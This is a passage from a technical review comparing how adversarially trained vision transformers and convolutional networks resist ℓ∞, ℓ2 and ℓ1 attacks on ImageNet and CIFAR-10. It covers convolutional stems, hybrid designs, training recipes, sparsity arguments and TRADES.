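Within each row, the hierarchical networks lead the ViT by four to seven points, whichever token mixer they use. In the one row with both, Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B differ by 0.3 points, or 17 images out of 5,000. This fits the control experiment with the small models, and here all three networks have nearly the same number of parameters. The ViT-B figure in the last row comes from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), which compared four ARES models with human judgements and confirmed their AutoAttack results on a random sample of 1,000 images. The sampling error of about 1.6 points is too small to account for the gap.

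The size of the ViT's deficit is less certain than its direction. Singh and colleagues also list a ViT-B that Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal trained for 300 epochs with heavy augmentation and two attack steps. It reached 53.5%, only 2.3 points below the ConvNeXt-B from ARES-Bench. Isotropic networks such as the ViT benefit more from long training, so comparisons after 50 or 90 epochs probably exaggerate their deficit.

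Both groups that trained Swin drew a different conclusion from their results. *EasyRobust* reports that its ViT-S was 4.3 points more robust than its ResNet-50 and presents this as an advantage of transformers over CNNs. But ResNet-50 is an old design, and its lower robustness is weak evidence about convolution in general, because ConvNeXt-T, at 48.6%, is more robust than any ViT-S with a patch stem in these studies.

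Liu, Dong and colleagues likewise concluded that adversarial training works much better on transformers than on CNNs, and called Swin the best architecture. On the sample of 1,000 images, the four models that Reznik and colleagues took from the benchmark scored as follows:

- Swin-L, 62.3%
- ConvNeXt-L, 60.1%
- ViT-B, 49.7%
- ResNet-101, 42.2%

Swin-L has the highest score, but ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, is second, more than ten points ahead of the ViT, which is less than half its size. ResNet-101 is smaller still and, as Reznik and colleagues point out, had a shorter training schedule with SGD and weaker augmentation. Liu, Dong and colleagues credit Swin's success to its combination of hierarchical layout and self-attention, which they think lets adversarial training concentrate on global features. The layout is a plausible cause, but self-attention is a weaker candidate because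 ConvNeXt does nearly as well without it and ViT, whose attention is more global than Swin's, does much worse.

ARES-Bench is more useful for its testing method. For each image, Liu, Dong and colleagues searched for the smallest radius at which an attack succeeds, then used these radii to plot each model's accuracy against radius. This avoids relying on a single radius, which had made the early studies disagree.

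The benchmark also measures accuracy on ten test sets that range from ordinary ImageNet photographs to sketches and corrupted images. ConvNeXt-B's average accuracy across these sets fell from 49.3% with normal training to 42.9% with adversarial training, while ViT-B's rose from 35.8% to 39.1%. ViT-B probably improved because its normally trained version was weak, with a clean accuracy of only 75.8%, compared with 81.8% for the same architecture trained with DeiT's recipe.

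By the end of 2023, the best results for ConvNeXt and Swin, the two hierarchical designs, were nearly equal. Singh and colleagues' most robust model, a ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem and 250 epochs of three-step adversarial training, reached 56.3% robust accuracy at the normal image size, a lead of six images out of 5,000 over the Swin-B from ARES-Bench.

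## Convolutional stems and hybrid networks, 2021 to 2023

In 2021, Shao and colleagues found that using convolutions instead of a simple patch layer to produce a ViT's tokens made undefended ViTs easier to fool. In a seemingly conflicting result, Singh and colleagues found in 2023 that this change made adversarially trained ViTs more robust.

Shao and colleagues tested a hybrid that takes its tokens from ResNet-50 feature maps. The table compares it with the plain ViT-B/16, with all figures in percent. The last two columns give accuracy when only the high or only the low frequencies of a PGD perturbation are kept.

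| Undefended model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 0.001 | PGD, 0.001 | High frequencies, 0.003 | Low frequencies, 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7 | 39.8 | 48.9 | 53.1 | 64.3 |
| With ResNet features | 84.0 | 27.7 | 45.5 | 29.2 | 81.4 |

The hybrid lost 12 points under AutoAttack and became much more sensitive to fine detail. T2T-ViT-14, which merges neighbouring tokens before its transformer blocks, showed the same pattern, with 20.5% accuracy under high-frequency perturbations and 77.2% under low-frequency ones. Shao and colleagues suggest that such front ends raise clean accuracy by learning edges and lines that recur in the training images, and that small perturbations easily disturb these patterns. However, these two public checkpoints differ by eight points in clean accuracy, which suggests that their training differed too.

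### Four small convolutions instead of one large patch

The stem that Singh and colleagues gave ViT-S comes from *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better* (2021), which introduced it to make normal training more stable. Four layers of 3×3 filters replace the single layer that reads 16×16 patches. Each layer moves in steps of two pixels and so halves the resolution:

224×224×3 → 112×112×48 → 56×56×96 → 28×28×192 → 14×14×384.

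Layer normalization and GELU follow each convolution. The stem produces the usual 196 tokens with 384 entries each, so the transformer blocks can stay as they are. But each token depends on a region of 31×31 pixels, and neighbouring tokens share about half of their pixels, whereas those from a patch stem share none.

The original convolutional stem used batch normalization and ReLU, and came with one fewer transformer block to offset the extra computation. Singh and colleagues evidently kept all the blocks, because their ViT-S grew from 22.1 to 22.8 million parameters and needed 8% more computation. They used the same stem for the isotropic ConvNeXt-S.

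ConvNeXt-T starts from 4×4 patches, so its new stem can halve the resolution only twice. The stem has two 3×3 convolutions, again with stride 2, each followed by layer normalization and GELU. This adds 0.1% to the parameters and 3% to the computation. The new stem for ConvNeXt-B has a third convolution that keeps the resolution unchanged.

No normally trained weights existed for networks with these stems, so Singh and colleagues attached a randomly initialized stem to public weights and trained the whole network normally for 50 or 100 epochs before adversarial training. The resulting networks were 0.5 to 1.1 points less accurate on clean images than the public patch versions, so the convolutional stems did not benefit from a more accurate starting network.

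### What the stem adds at the trained radius

The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of each network with a patch stem and then with a convolutional stem, after 300 epochs of adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255. All columns except the first show accuracy under AutoAttack. The last two cover attacks not used in training, ℓ2 attacks with a radius of 2 and ℓ1 attacks with a radius of 75.

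| Network | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 69.2 → 72.5 | 44.0 → 48.1 | 37.5 → 50.4 | 15.1 → 26.7 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 69.0 → 70.2 | 44.2 → 45.9 | 36.6 → 49.2 | 14.9 → 27.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 72.4 → 72.7 | 48.6 → 49.5 | 38.0 → 48.4 | 14.9 → 24.5 |

The new stem helped ViT-S most against ℓ∞ attacks, while ConvNeXt-T gained little more than the sampling error. When both models were trained with two attack steps, the stem cut ConvNeXt-T's lead over ViT-S from 4.6 points to 1.4, closing about two thirds of the gap without any change to the ViT's attention or isotropic layout. A third attack step in training raised ConvNeXt-T with the new stem to 50.2%.

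The same happened in the base-size models. After 50 epochs, the stem raised ViT-B from 50.0% to 52.6% but ConvNeXt-B only from 54.3% to 54.4%, which cut the gap from 4.3 points to 1.8. After 250 epochs with convolutional stems, ViT-B reached 54.7% and ConvNeXt-B reached 56.1%, or 56.3% with three-step training.

A separate experiment on ResNet-50 suggests why stem design matters. In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) adversarially trained the network with different first layers and tested each version on the full ImageNet validation set, using ten-step PGD at 4/255.

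| Start of the network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 7×7 filters, then pooling (original) | 56.1 | 30.6 |
| 4×4 filters, steps of 4 (patch stem) | 55.4 | 31.7 |
| 2×2 filters, steps of 2 (smaller patches) | 56.4 | 31.9 |
| 4×4 filters, steps of 3 | 55.8 | 32.4 |
| 4×4 filters, steps of 2 | 56.6 | 32.8 |
| 4×4 filters, steps of 1 | 56.7 | 33.2 |
| 7×7 filters, no pooling | 57.1 | 33.1 |

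In the last row, the first residual block, rather than the pooling step, halves the resolution. Smaller patches alone gained only 0.2 points over the patch stem, while increasing the overlap between the 4×4 filters gained up to 1.5. Repeated runs of the original network varied by about 0.15 points, so the effect of overlap is probably real. Smaller steps also mean more positions and more computation in the first layer, which may contribute. The stem accounts for only a modest part of a ResNet's robustness. When Peng and colleagues combined all their changes, including a different depth and width and a smooth activation function, robust accuracy under PGD rose by nine points, one of which came from the new stem.

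### How both findings can hold

Shao and colleagues attacked undefended networks at 0.26/255, while Singh and colleagues attacked adversarially trained ones at a radius 15 times larger. The difference in training is the most likely reason for their opposite results. Normal training rewards any pattern that helps classify clean images, and convolutions make fine patterns easy to learn. Adversarial training penalizes a network for relying on patterns that an attacker can erase, so convolutions have to learn more robust features.

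The front ends also differ greatly in size. According to *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better*, the ResNet section in the original hybrid ViT has 40 convolutional layers, whereas the stems the paper proposes have five to seven. Forty layers can do much of the recognition before the transformer receives any tokens, while so few can do little more than prepare the input. Convolution also doesn't always weaken an undefended transformer. Mao and colleagues made DeiT-Ti more robust to FGSM by adding depthwise convolutions to its fully connected layers.

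None of these studies varied the training and the stem together. Singh and colleagues had the networks to do so, because they gave every model with a convolutional stem standard training before adversarial training, but they report only clean accuracy for these undefended versions. Running AutoAttack on them and on their patch-stem counterparts, at a perturbation size of 0.001, would show whether a light stem also makes an undefended ViT easier to fool.

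Wang and colleagues found that larger patches in the stem of undefended ResNets improved results on unusual images but could lower clean accuracy. This fits the idea that normally trained networks rely too much on fine detail when the stem preserves it, though the tests included no computed perturbations.

### The larger effect on ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks

The stem's effect on ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks was several times larger than its effect on ℓ∞ attacks. These attacks limit the total change,

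‖δ‖₁ = Σ|δᵢ| and ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σδᵢ²),

so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot and leave the rest alone. At an ℓ1 radius of 75, for example, the attacker may move 75 of the 150,528 values all the way from 0 to 1. After 300 epochs, the three small networks gained 10 to 13 points against each of these attacks.

The convolutional stem's benefit to ConvNeXt-T depends on the rest of the training recipe. With normally trained starting weights and only random crops as augmentation, both stems gave 42.4% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks. Heavy augmentation then lowered the patch version to 38.1% and raised the convolutional one to 47.8%. The ConvNeXt-T that Debenedetti and colleagues had trained with a patch stem and light augmentation reached 45.3% under ℓ2 attacks and 21.8% under ℓ1 attacks, only about three points below the convolutional version after 300 epochs. Much of the convolutional stem's apparent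 benefit to ConvNeXt-T therefore comes from avoiding the patch version's loss of accuracy under heavy augmentation. ViT-S with the convolutional stem was 4 to 13 points more accurate than its patch version under ℓ2 attacks at every stage of the recipe.

The benefit was also smaller in large models. After 50 epochs, the stem raised ViT-B's accuracy under ℓ2 attacks from 52.1% to 54.4% but lowered it under ℓ1 attacks from 33.1% to 31.2%. ConvNeXt-B gained 1.5 points under ℓ2 and 1 point under ℓ1.

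Singh and colleagues also tried the reverse change, replacing the standard convolutional stem of InternImage with a patch stem. InternImage is a hierarchical convolutional network whose filters can shift the positions they read from. Its accuracy stayed at 47.0% under ℓ∞ attacks, but fell from 48.5% to 47.2% under ℓ2 attacks and from 25.9% to 24.5% under ℓ1 attacks. These drops are in the same direction as the other results, but they are about twice the sampling error of one measurement, and each version had only one training run. They are also far smaller than the differences in ConvNeXt-T, so a patch stem does not always greatly reduce robustness.

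### Possible explanations

Singh and colleagues leave open why the stem helps so much against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. It may make the network easier to train, which would help because adversarial training is harder than normal training. *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better* found that ViTs with convolutional stems depend less on the choice of optimizer and settings. *Scaled ReLU Matters for Training Vision Transformers* (2021) adds that a convolutional stem makes the tokens more diverse, and attributes both this and the greater stability to the stem's use of ReLU. Singh and colleagues' stems contain GELU, so that argument would need extending to cover them. Easier training could explain why ViT-S gained more than ConvNeXt-T against ℓ∞ attacks. It explains less well why ConvNeXt-T gained ten points against ℓ2 attacks and only one against ℓ∞.

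Experiments with other ViT-S stems show that the two kinds of gain do not always occur together. Singh and colleagues initialized these stems with random weights and trained each network adversarially for 50 epochs.

| Stem of ViT-S | Computation (billion operations) | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches | 4.61 | 39.2 | 37.4 | 16.5 |
| Four halvings (the chosen design) | 4.99 | 43.3 | 46.3 | 27.0 |
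| Four halvings, fewer channels | 4.71 | 41.1 | 45.3 | 28.3 |
| Two reductions by a factor of four, then two more layers | 4.81 | 39.3 | 45.8 | 33.2 |

The stem in the last row did not improve accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks but doubled it under ℓ1 attacks, so better ℓ1 and ℓ2 results are not just a by-product of higher ℓ∞ robustness. The version with fewer channels gives most of the benefit with only 2% more computation than the patch stem, so extra computation is not a good explanation either.

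Filter size does not consistently predict robustness. In ConvNeXt-T, a first layer of 7×7 filters gave 38.8% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks, 5×5 filters gave 44.2% and 3×3 filters gave 47.8%. But the difference between 5×5 and 3×3 became negligible when Singh and colleagues trained both networks normally before adversarial training. The stem in the last row of the ViT-S table also did very well, although it starts with 7×7 filters.

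An earlier result complicates matters further. Croce and Hein replaced ResNet-50's own overlapping stem with a patch stem, and accuracy under ℓ2 attacks rose from 16.7% to 35.4%, with almost no change under ℓ∞ attacks. They conjecture that a patch stem reduces the dimension of the input by processing separate groups of pixels. For d numbers,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞,

so the two norms are closer to each other when d is small, and training against one should protect better against the other. For a whole image √d is 388, while for the 48 values in a 4×4 patch it is about 7.

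However, bringing back overlap made ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S stronger against ℓ2 attacks, and it should have made them weaker if separate groups of pixels were the main cause. A 4×4 patch also holds fewer values than the 64 channels that ResNet-50's first layer produces, so it's unclear how much the stem reduces anything. The two results are compatible if ResNet's combination of large filters and pooling is unusually bad, patches are better, and a series of small convolutions is better still, but this describes the ranking without explaining it.

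### Networks that mix attention and convolution throughout

A stem affects only the start of a network. Other designs combine features of both families all the way through, in quite different ways:

| Network | Attention | Local mixing | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT | Between channels | Depthwise convolutions in every block | Constant |
| Swin | Between tokens in the same window | Through the windows themselves | Falls in stages |
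| CoAtNet | Between tokens, in later stages | Convolutions in earlier stages | Falls in stages |

Debenedetti and colleagues chose XCiT for their light training recipe after a test on 100 ImageNet classes. With the standard recipe, XCiT-S12 reached 54.8% accuracy under the first of AutoAttack's attacks, compared with 33.3% for DeiT-S. On the full ImageNet, however, XCiT-S12 was four points behind DeiT-S with the standard recipe and four points ahead with the light one. When trained with the light recipe on ℓ2 attacks, XCiT-S12 reached 39.9% against such attacks at a radius of 3, between DeiT-S, which uses plain attention, at 36.2% and the purely convolutional ConvNeXt-T at 41.4%. Singh and colleagues tested the versions trained on ℓ∞ attacks against other kinds of attack. XCiT-S12 kept 46.2% under ℓ2 attacks and 22.7% under ℓ1 attacks, about one point more than ConvNeXt-T in each case.

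Swin behaves much like ConvNeXt under attack. Singh and colleagues tested the Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B from ARES-Bench, which had nearly equal ℓ∞ robustness. Swin-B kept 47.9% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks and 23.9% under ℓ1 attacks, compared with 44.7% and 21.2% for ConvNeXt-B. ViT-B with a convolutional stem did much better, with 56.3% and 32.1%. Attention within windows evidently does not protect a model as well as a ViT's global attention and constant resolution, although the training recipes also differed.

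*Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Liu, Tang et al., 2022) compares 20 architectures, including CoAtNet, on CIFAR-10 after adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255. It counts an image as robust only if the model withstands all of the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. CoAtNet came second with 32.2%, compared with 29.2% for ViT, 25.0% for Swin and 14.3% for ResNet. But CvT, which also combines convolution with attention, came last with 8.8%, so whether a network is a hybrid is a poor guide to its robustness. Against ℓ∞ attacks alone, ResNet was ahead of all of these, with 45.4% under AutoAttack compared with 39.9% for CoAtNet.

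Liu, Tang and colleagues also varied which of CoAtNet's four stages use attention:

| Stages 1 to 4 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution in all four | 79.1 | 35.6 | 27.6 |
| Attention in stage 2 | 78.7 | 34.6 | 26.7 |
| Attention in stages 2 and 3 | 77.8 | 37.9 | 30.0 |
| Attention in stages 2, 3 and 4 | 74.3 | 37.3 | 30.3 |

They argue that attention makes more of the network's weights nearly zero. In their theoretical analysis, this limits how much worse a model does on new adversarial examples than on its training data. The results in the table support this only modestly. Three stages of attention added 2.7 points, and a single stage made the network slightly worse. CoAtNet without any attention was still 13 points ahead of ResNet, so most of its advantage must come from something else in its design or training. Encouraging near-zero weights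 directly in a ResNet gained only about two points.

The first layer had a much larger effect in the same study. PVTv2, a hierarchical transformer, had the best result under the combined attacks when the small CIFAR-10 images were split into patches 4 pixels wide. With single-pixel patches, its accuracy rose from 38.2% to 46.6% under ℓ∞ attacks, slightly above ResNet's, but fell from 46.1% to 24.8% under ℓ1 attacks.

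## Attacks of a kind not used in training, 2022 to 2025

Most of the adversarially trained models compared so far were trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations, but attackers can use other kinds. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) warned in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* that ℓ∞ tests give a narrow view of robustness. They assembled a set of other attacks, four of them new, and found that the defenses of the time gave little protection against them. To test robustness to attacks not used in training, comparisons of transformers and CNNs mostly use ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, which can reveal differences between models that look equally robust under ℓ∞.

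### What ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets allow

With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual ImageNet radii are 75 for ℓ1 and 2 for ℓ2. Both norms limit the total change, so an attacker can concentrate the change on a few values. The table shows how much an attacker can change each selected value, in levels of 1/255, when the allowed change is spread evenly over some of an image's 150,528 values.

| Values changed | ℓ∞ radius 4/255 | ℓ2 radius 2 | ℓ1 radius 75 |
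|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 255 | 255 |
| 100 | 4 | 51 | 191 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 16 | 19 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 5.1 | 1.9 |
| 150,528 (all) | 4 | 1.3 | 0.13 |

Both budgets allow much smaller changes to each value than the ℓ∞ limit does if the perturbation is spread over the whole image, but the ℓ2 budget allows changes nearly 13 times that limit if the perturbation is concentrated on 100 values. A model that resists every ℓ∞ perturbation of 4/255 is therefore guaranteed to resist ℓ2 perturbations only up to a length of 4/255 (0.016), less than a hundredth of the usual ℓ2 radius.

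A linear unit shows how training against one norm can leave a model exposed to another. If the unit has weights w, an attacker with radius ε can shift its output by at most ε‖w‖₁ under ℓ∞, ε‖w‖₂ under ℓ2, and ε times the largest weight under ℓ1. Consider two units that detect the same object:

| Unit | Shift under ℓ∞ | Shift under ℓ2 | Shift under ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 inputs with weights of 0.01 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
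| 100 inputs with weights of 0.5 | 0.8 | 10 | 37.5 |

If both units give the same output on clean images, adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks should favor the second, because these attacks shift its output only half as far as the first's. But an ℓ2 attack shifts the second unit's output five times as far as the first's, and an ℓ1 attack shifts it 50 times as far.

### A tie under ℓ∞ that hides a gap

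Bai and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a DeiT-S against ℓ∞ attacks and reported that they were about equally robust to attacks of that kind. Singh and colleagues tested both models again on 5,000 images, using AutoAttack in the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms. They also found similar robust accuracy under ℓ∞, at 35.5% for ResNet-50 and 36.6% for DeiT-S. But DeiT-S was much more robust to the two kinds of attack not used in training. ResNet-50 had a robust accuracy of 18.2% under ℓ2 and 3.9% under ℓ1, compared with 41.4% and 21.8% for DeiT-S.

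Croce and Hein tested more networks and more kinds of attack on 1,000 images. One attack can change 100 pixels to any colour, and another can repaint a frame two pixels wide around the image. All the networks had been trained only against ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255. The figures are robust accuracy in percent.

| Model | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | 100 pixels | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Bai and colleagues | 36.7 | 15.6 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 19.7 |
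| ResNet-50, retrained | 36.7 | 19.2 | 3.9 | 6.6 | 24.3 |
| ResNet-50 with patch stem and depthwise filters | 44.0 | 34.3 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 20.8 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 46.2 | 30.6 | 9.2 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| DeiT-S, Bai and colleagues | 35.6 | 40.1 | 21.7 | 24.5 | 25.8 |
| XCiT-S | 41.7 | 45.3 | 22.2 | 20.8 | 21.6 |

The retrained ResNet-50 used AdamW, two attack steps and normally trained starting weights, but was still 21 points behind DeiT-S under ℓ2, so the older recipe does not fully explain its weakness. The patch stem and depthwise filters closed most of the ℓ2 gap without adding attention, so the weakness isn't general to convolution either. ConvNeXt-T was the most robust model under ℓ∞ but trailed both transformers by about ten points or more under ℓ2 and ℓ1. The models differed much less under the frame attack, where the retrained ResNet-50 came close to DeiT-S.

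### ViT and ConvNeXt under one recipe

A fairer test of modern CNNs compares the base-size models ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B, which Singh and colleagues trained for 250 epochs with the same recipe. Both had convolutional stems, which usually improve results on unseen attacks. ConvNeXt-B was slightly more accurate under ℓ∞ attacks, but ViT-B was more accurate under ℓ2 attacks (56.3% to 49.1%) and ℓ1 attacks (32.1% to 23.3%).

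The gap was much smaller between small models. With convolutional stems, ViT-S was about two points ahead of ConvNeXt-T under both norms. The isotropic ConvNeXt-S, which has the ViT's layout but no attention, was 1.2 points behind ViT-S under ℓ2 and 1.2 points ahead under ℓ1. At this size, convolution did as well as attention when the layout was the same. None of these studies trained a base-size isotropic ConvNeXt, so the larger gap at that size could come from attention, the layout or both.

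### How training changes the ranking

The training recipe can matter more than the choice between these architectures. The table shows how accurate the networks with patch stems were under ℓ2 attacks, then under ℓ1 attacks, as Singh and colleagues improved their recipe. Each row adds one change to the row above.

| Recipe | ConvNeXt-T | Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, random crops | 28.9 / 8.8 | 20.8 / 4.0 | 35.5 / 15.1 |
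| Normally trained starting weights | 42.4 / 18.9 | 38.3 / 17.0 | 34.5 / 12.6 |
| Heavy augmentation | 38.1 / 14.9 | 36.5 / 17.7 | 37.3 / 16.2 |
| 300 epochs instead of 50 | 38.0 / 14.9 | 36.6 / 14.9 | 37.5 / 15.1 |

When training started from random weights, ViT-S was 6.6 points ahead of ConvNeXt-T under ℓ2. Starting from normally trained weights raised ConvNeXt-T's score by 13.5 points and lowered ViT-S's by one, which put ConvNeXt-T 7.9 points ahead. After the last step, all three networks were within 1.4 points of one another in both norms. The comparison could therefore favor either family or show a tie, depending on the step at which a researcher stopped.

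Results from different groups vary just as much for a fixed architecture. All these models have patch stems and trained against ℓ∞ at 4/255:

| Model | Trained by | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Bai and colleagues | 36.6 | 41.4 | 21.8 |
| ViT-S | *EasyRobust* | 39.2 | 32.2 | 10.5 |
| ViT-S | Singh and colleagues | 44.0 | 37.5 | 15.1 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Debenedetti and colleagues | 44.4 | 45.3 | 21.8 |
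| ConvNeXt-T | Singh and colleagues | 48.6 | 38.0 | 14.9 |

For both architectures, the version with the lowest ℓ∞ accuracy did best against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. Researchers choose training recipes by their ℓ∞ results, so they may adopt some that improve ℓ∞ robustness but reduce ℓ1 and ℓ2 robustness.

Architectural changes can have the same side effect. In Croce and Hein's conversion of ResNet to ConvNeXt, replacing ReLU with GELU in the original ResNet-50 slightly raised ℓ∞ accuracy but lowered ℓ2 accuracy from 16.7% to 13.6%. Layer scale, which had helped ConvNeXt-T under ℓ∞, lowered its ℓ2 accuracy by 7.2 points. The trade-off is not fixed, however, since GELU improved accuracy under both norms when the network already had a patch stem.

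### Twenty architectures on CIFAR-10

Liu, Tang and colleagues compared 20 architectures and made the broadest claim that transformers resist unseen attacks better. They trained every model from scratch with AdamW for 100 epochs, on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette. On CIFAR-10 they used radii of 8/255 for ℓ∞, 1.5 for ℓ2 and 40 for ℓ1, and ranked the models by worst-case accuracy, the share of images a model classifies correctly under every attack. The table gives part of the ranking, with accuracies in percent.

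| Architecture | Clean | ℓ∞, AutoAttack | ℓ2, PGD | ℓ1, PGD | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVTv2 | 76.0 | 38.2 | 35.8 | 46.1 | 33.5 |
| CoAtNet | 77.7 | 39.9 | 33.8 | 42.3 | 32.2 |
| ViT | 78.8 | 38.0 | 30.9 | 39.3 | 29.2 |
| MLP-Mixer | 62.9 | 31.8 | 29.3 | 36.5 | 27.4 |
| PoolFormer | 73.7 | 38.9 | 28.8 | 34.3 | 27.4 |
| VGG | 84.3 | 41.7 | 26.8 | 31.5 | 25.3 |
| Swin | 80.4 | 41.3 | 26.6 | 30.5 | 25.0 |
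| WideResNet | 89.5 | 44.1 | 22.6 | 23.7 | 20.9 |
| ResNet | 87.9 | 45.4 | 17.5 | 15.9 | 14.3 |
| CvT | 73.8 | 33.7 | 12.8 | 9.3 | 8.8 |

Liu, Tang and colleagues conclude that transformers often generalize better to other attacks, while CNNs overfit to the ℓ∞ attack used in training. The ResNet results fit this conclusion well. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since a ViT with 9.8 million parameters had a worst-case accuracy of 29.2% and a ResNeXt with 9.1 million had 12.2%. The group also reports similar results with TRADES, another form of adversarial training.

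But whether a model uses attention does not closely predict its rank. MLP-Mixer and PoolFormer, which have no attention, did better than Swin, as did VGG, a plain CNN from 2014. Much of PVTv2's lead comes from the size of its first patches. With single-pixel patches, its worst-case accuracy fell to 21.1%, almost the same as WideResNet's.

The ℓ1 column probably overstates robustness, because Liu, Tang and colleagues used PGD for ℓ1 and ℓ2 and AutoAttack only for ℓ∞. A standard ℓ1 attack can use part of its perturbation budget on changes that are lost when pixel values are clipped to between 0 and 1. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) showed how to project onto the ℓ1 limit and the pixel range together. Their stronger attack, which they added to an ℓ1 version of AutoAttack, showed that earlier work had overestimated ℓ1 robustness. The gap between PVTv2 and ResNet is too large to dismiss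 for this reason, especially as Bai and colleagues' models showed a similar gap on ImageNet under AutoAttack, but small differences in the ranking are less reliable.

### Sparse weights as an explanation

Liu, Tang and colleagues attribute the transformers' advantage to sparse weights, meaning that most weights are close to zero. Their argument uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. The lower it is, the closer results on new images should be to results on the training images. For linear classifiers whose weights satisfy ‖w‖ₚ ≤ Θ, adversarial training on n images with d values each increases this complexity by at most

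εΘ · d^(1 − 1/p) / √n.

The factor involving d is √d when p = 2, or about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, but is 1 for any image size when p = 1. Limiting the ℓ1 norm of the weights tends to make them sparse, so the group infers that sparse weights help. It extends the argument to a block with one attention layer.

The trained networks partly support this. In CoAtNet, the attention weights were the sparsest and the convolution weights the least sparse. On CIFAR-10, the share of weights smaller than 1% of the largest one was 0.65 for ViT and 0.15 for ResNet. On ImageNet, the shares were higher and closer together, at 0.95 and 0.92, and the gap in worst-case accuracy was also smaller, at 24.8% against 20.1%. This measure of sparsity is fragile because one unusually large weight can make all the others count as nearly zero.

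A more basic problem is that the formula describes ℓ∞ attacks. The factor εΘ · d^(1 − 1/p) is exactly the largest shift that an ℓ∞ attack can cause in such a classifier. The formula can therefore help explain why a model does worse on new images under the attack used in training, but not why the transformers resist ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks better. In the example with two linear units, the unit with fewer inputs is sparser and far more vulnerable to ℓ1 attacks. Sparse weights may still be associated with something useful in these networks, but the theory doesn't identify it.

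### TRADES

The study that most directly challenges the transformers' lead compares two forms of adversarial training. One is the standard method of Mądry and colleagues. The other is TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived by splitting a model's errors under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

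Natural error is the share of clean images that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for a permitted perturbation to cross it. If these are 15% and 35%, robust error is 50%. TRADES has a separate term for each part:

L = CE( f(x), y ) + β · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) ).

The cross-entropy CE is low when the model gives the correct label y a high probability on the clean image x. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how much the predicted probabilities change between the clean image and the attacked image x′, and β weights this divergence. Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the attacked one. The cross-entropy is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23, so the loss is 0.33 with β = 1 and 1.46 with β = 6. Standard adversarial training uses only the cross-entropy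 on the attacked image, which is 0.51 in this example.

The original method also changes the attack, which ignores the label and looks for the perturbation that most changes the prediction. It must start from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because the divergence has zero gradient at the clean image. Zhang and colleagues tested a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with 20-step PGD at a radius of 0.031. Raising β from 1 to 6 increased robust accuracy from 49.1% to 56.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 88.6% to 84.9%. Mądry and colleagues' network reached 47.0% robust accuracy and 87.3% clean accuracy.

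### Fine-tuning forty pretrained networks

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) reports the opposite ranking from the CIFAR-10 study. It covers 40 pretrained networks with 5 to 90 million parameters, adapted to six small datasets: everyday objects, aircraft, flowers, pets, cars and satellite images of land use. Each network trained with both losses, using ten-step attacks at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, under three protocols:

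- updating all weights for 50 epochs;
- updating all weights for five epochs;
- updating only the final linear classifier for 50 epochs.

The tests measured the accuracy of 1,440 trained models on clean images, under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks at the usual ImageNet radii, and on images with common corruptions such as blur and noise.

To rank the 80 combinations of network and loss within a protocol, the study uses a Borda score, a method borrowed from elections. Each pair of a dataset and a type of test is one voter v, which makes 30 voters, and each voter ranks the combinations by accuracy. Combination i then scores

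B(i) = Σᵥ ( mᵥ − rankᵥ(i) ),

where mᵥ is the number of ranks, normally 80. Take three models and two voters. If the first voter measures accuracies of 60%, 59% and 20%, the models get 2, 1 and 0 points. If the second measures 30%, 40% and 35%, they get 0, 2 and 1. The second model wins with 3 points. The score rewards consistency but ignores margins, so a lead of one percentage point earns as much as a lead of 39. The study therefore also adds up the 30 accuracies. Dividing that sum by 30 gives the average accuracy in this table, which shows selected results for updating all weights for 50 epochs.

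| Network | Loss | Borda rank | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet-22k | TRADES | 1 | 66.0 |
| CoAtNet-2, ImageNet-12k, then ImageNet | TRADES | 2 | 62.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet-22k, then ImageNet | TRADES | 5 | 56.7 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet-22k, then ImageNet | TRADES | 8 | 60.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet-22k | Standard | 11 | 53.3 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet-22k, then ImageNet | Standard | 13 | 55.9 |
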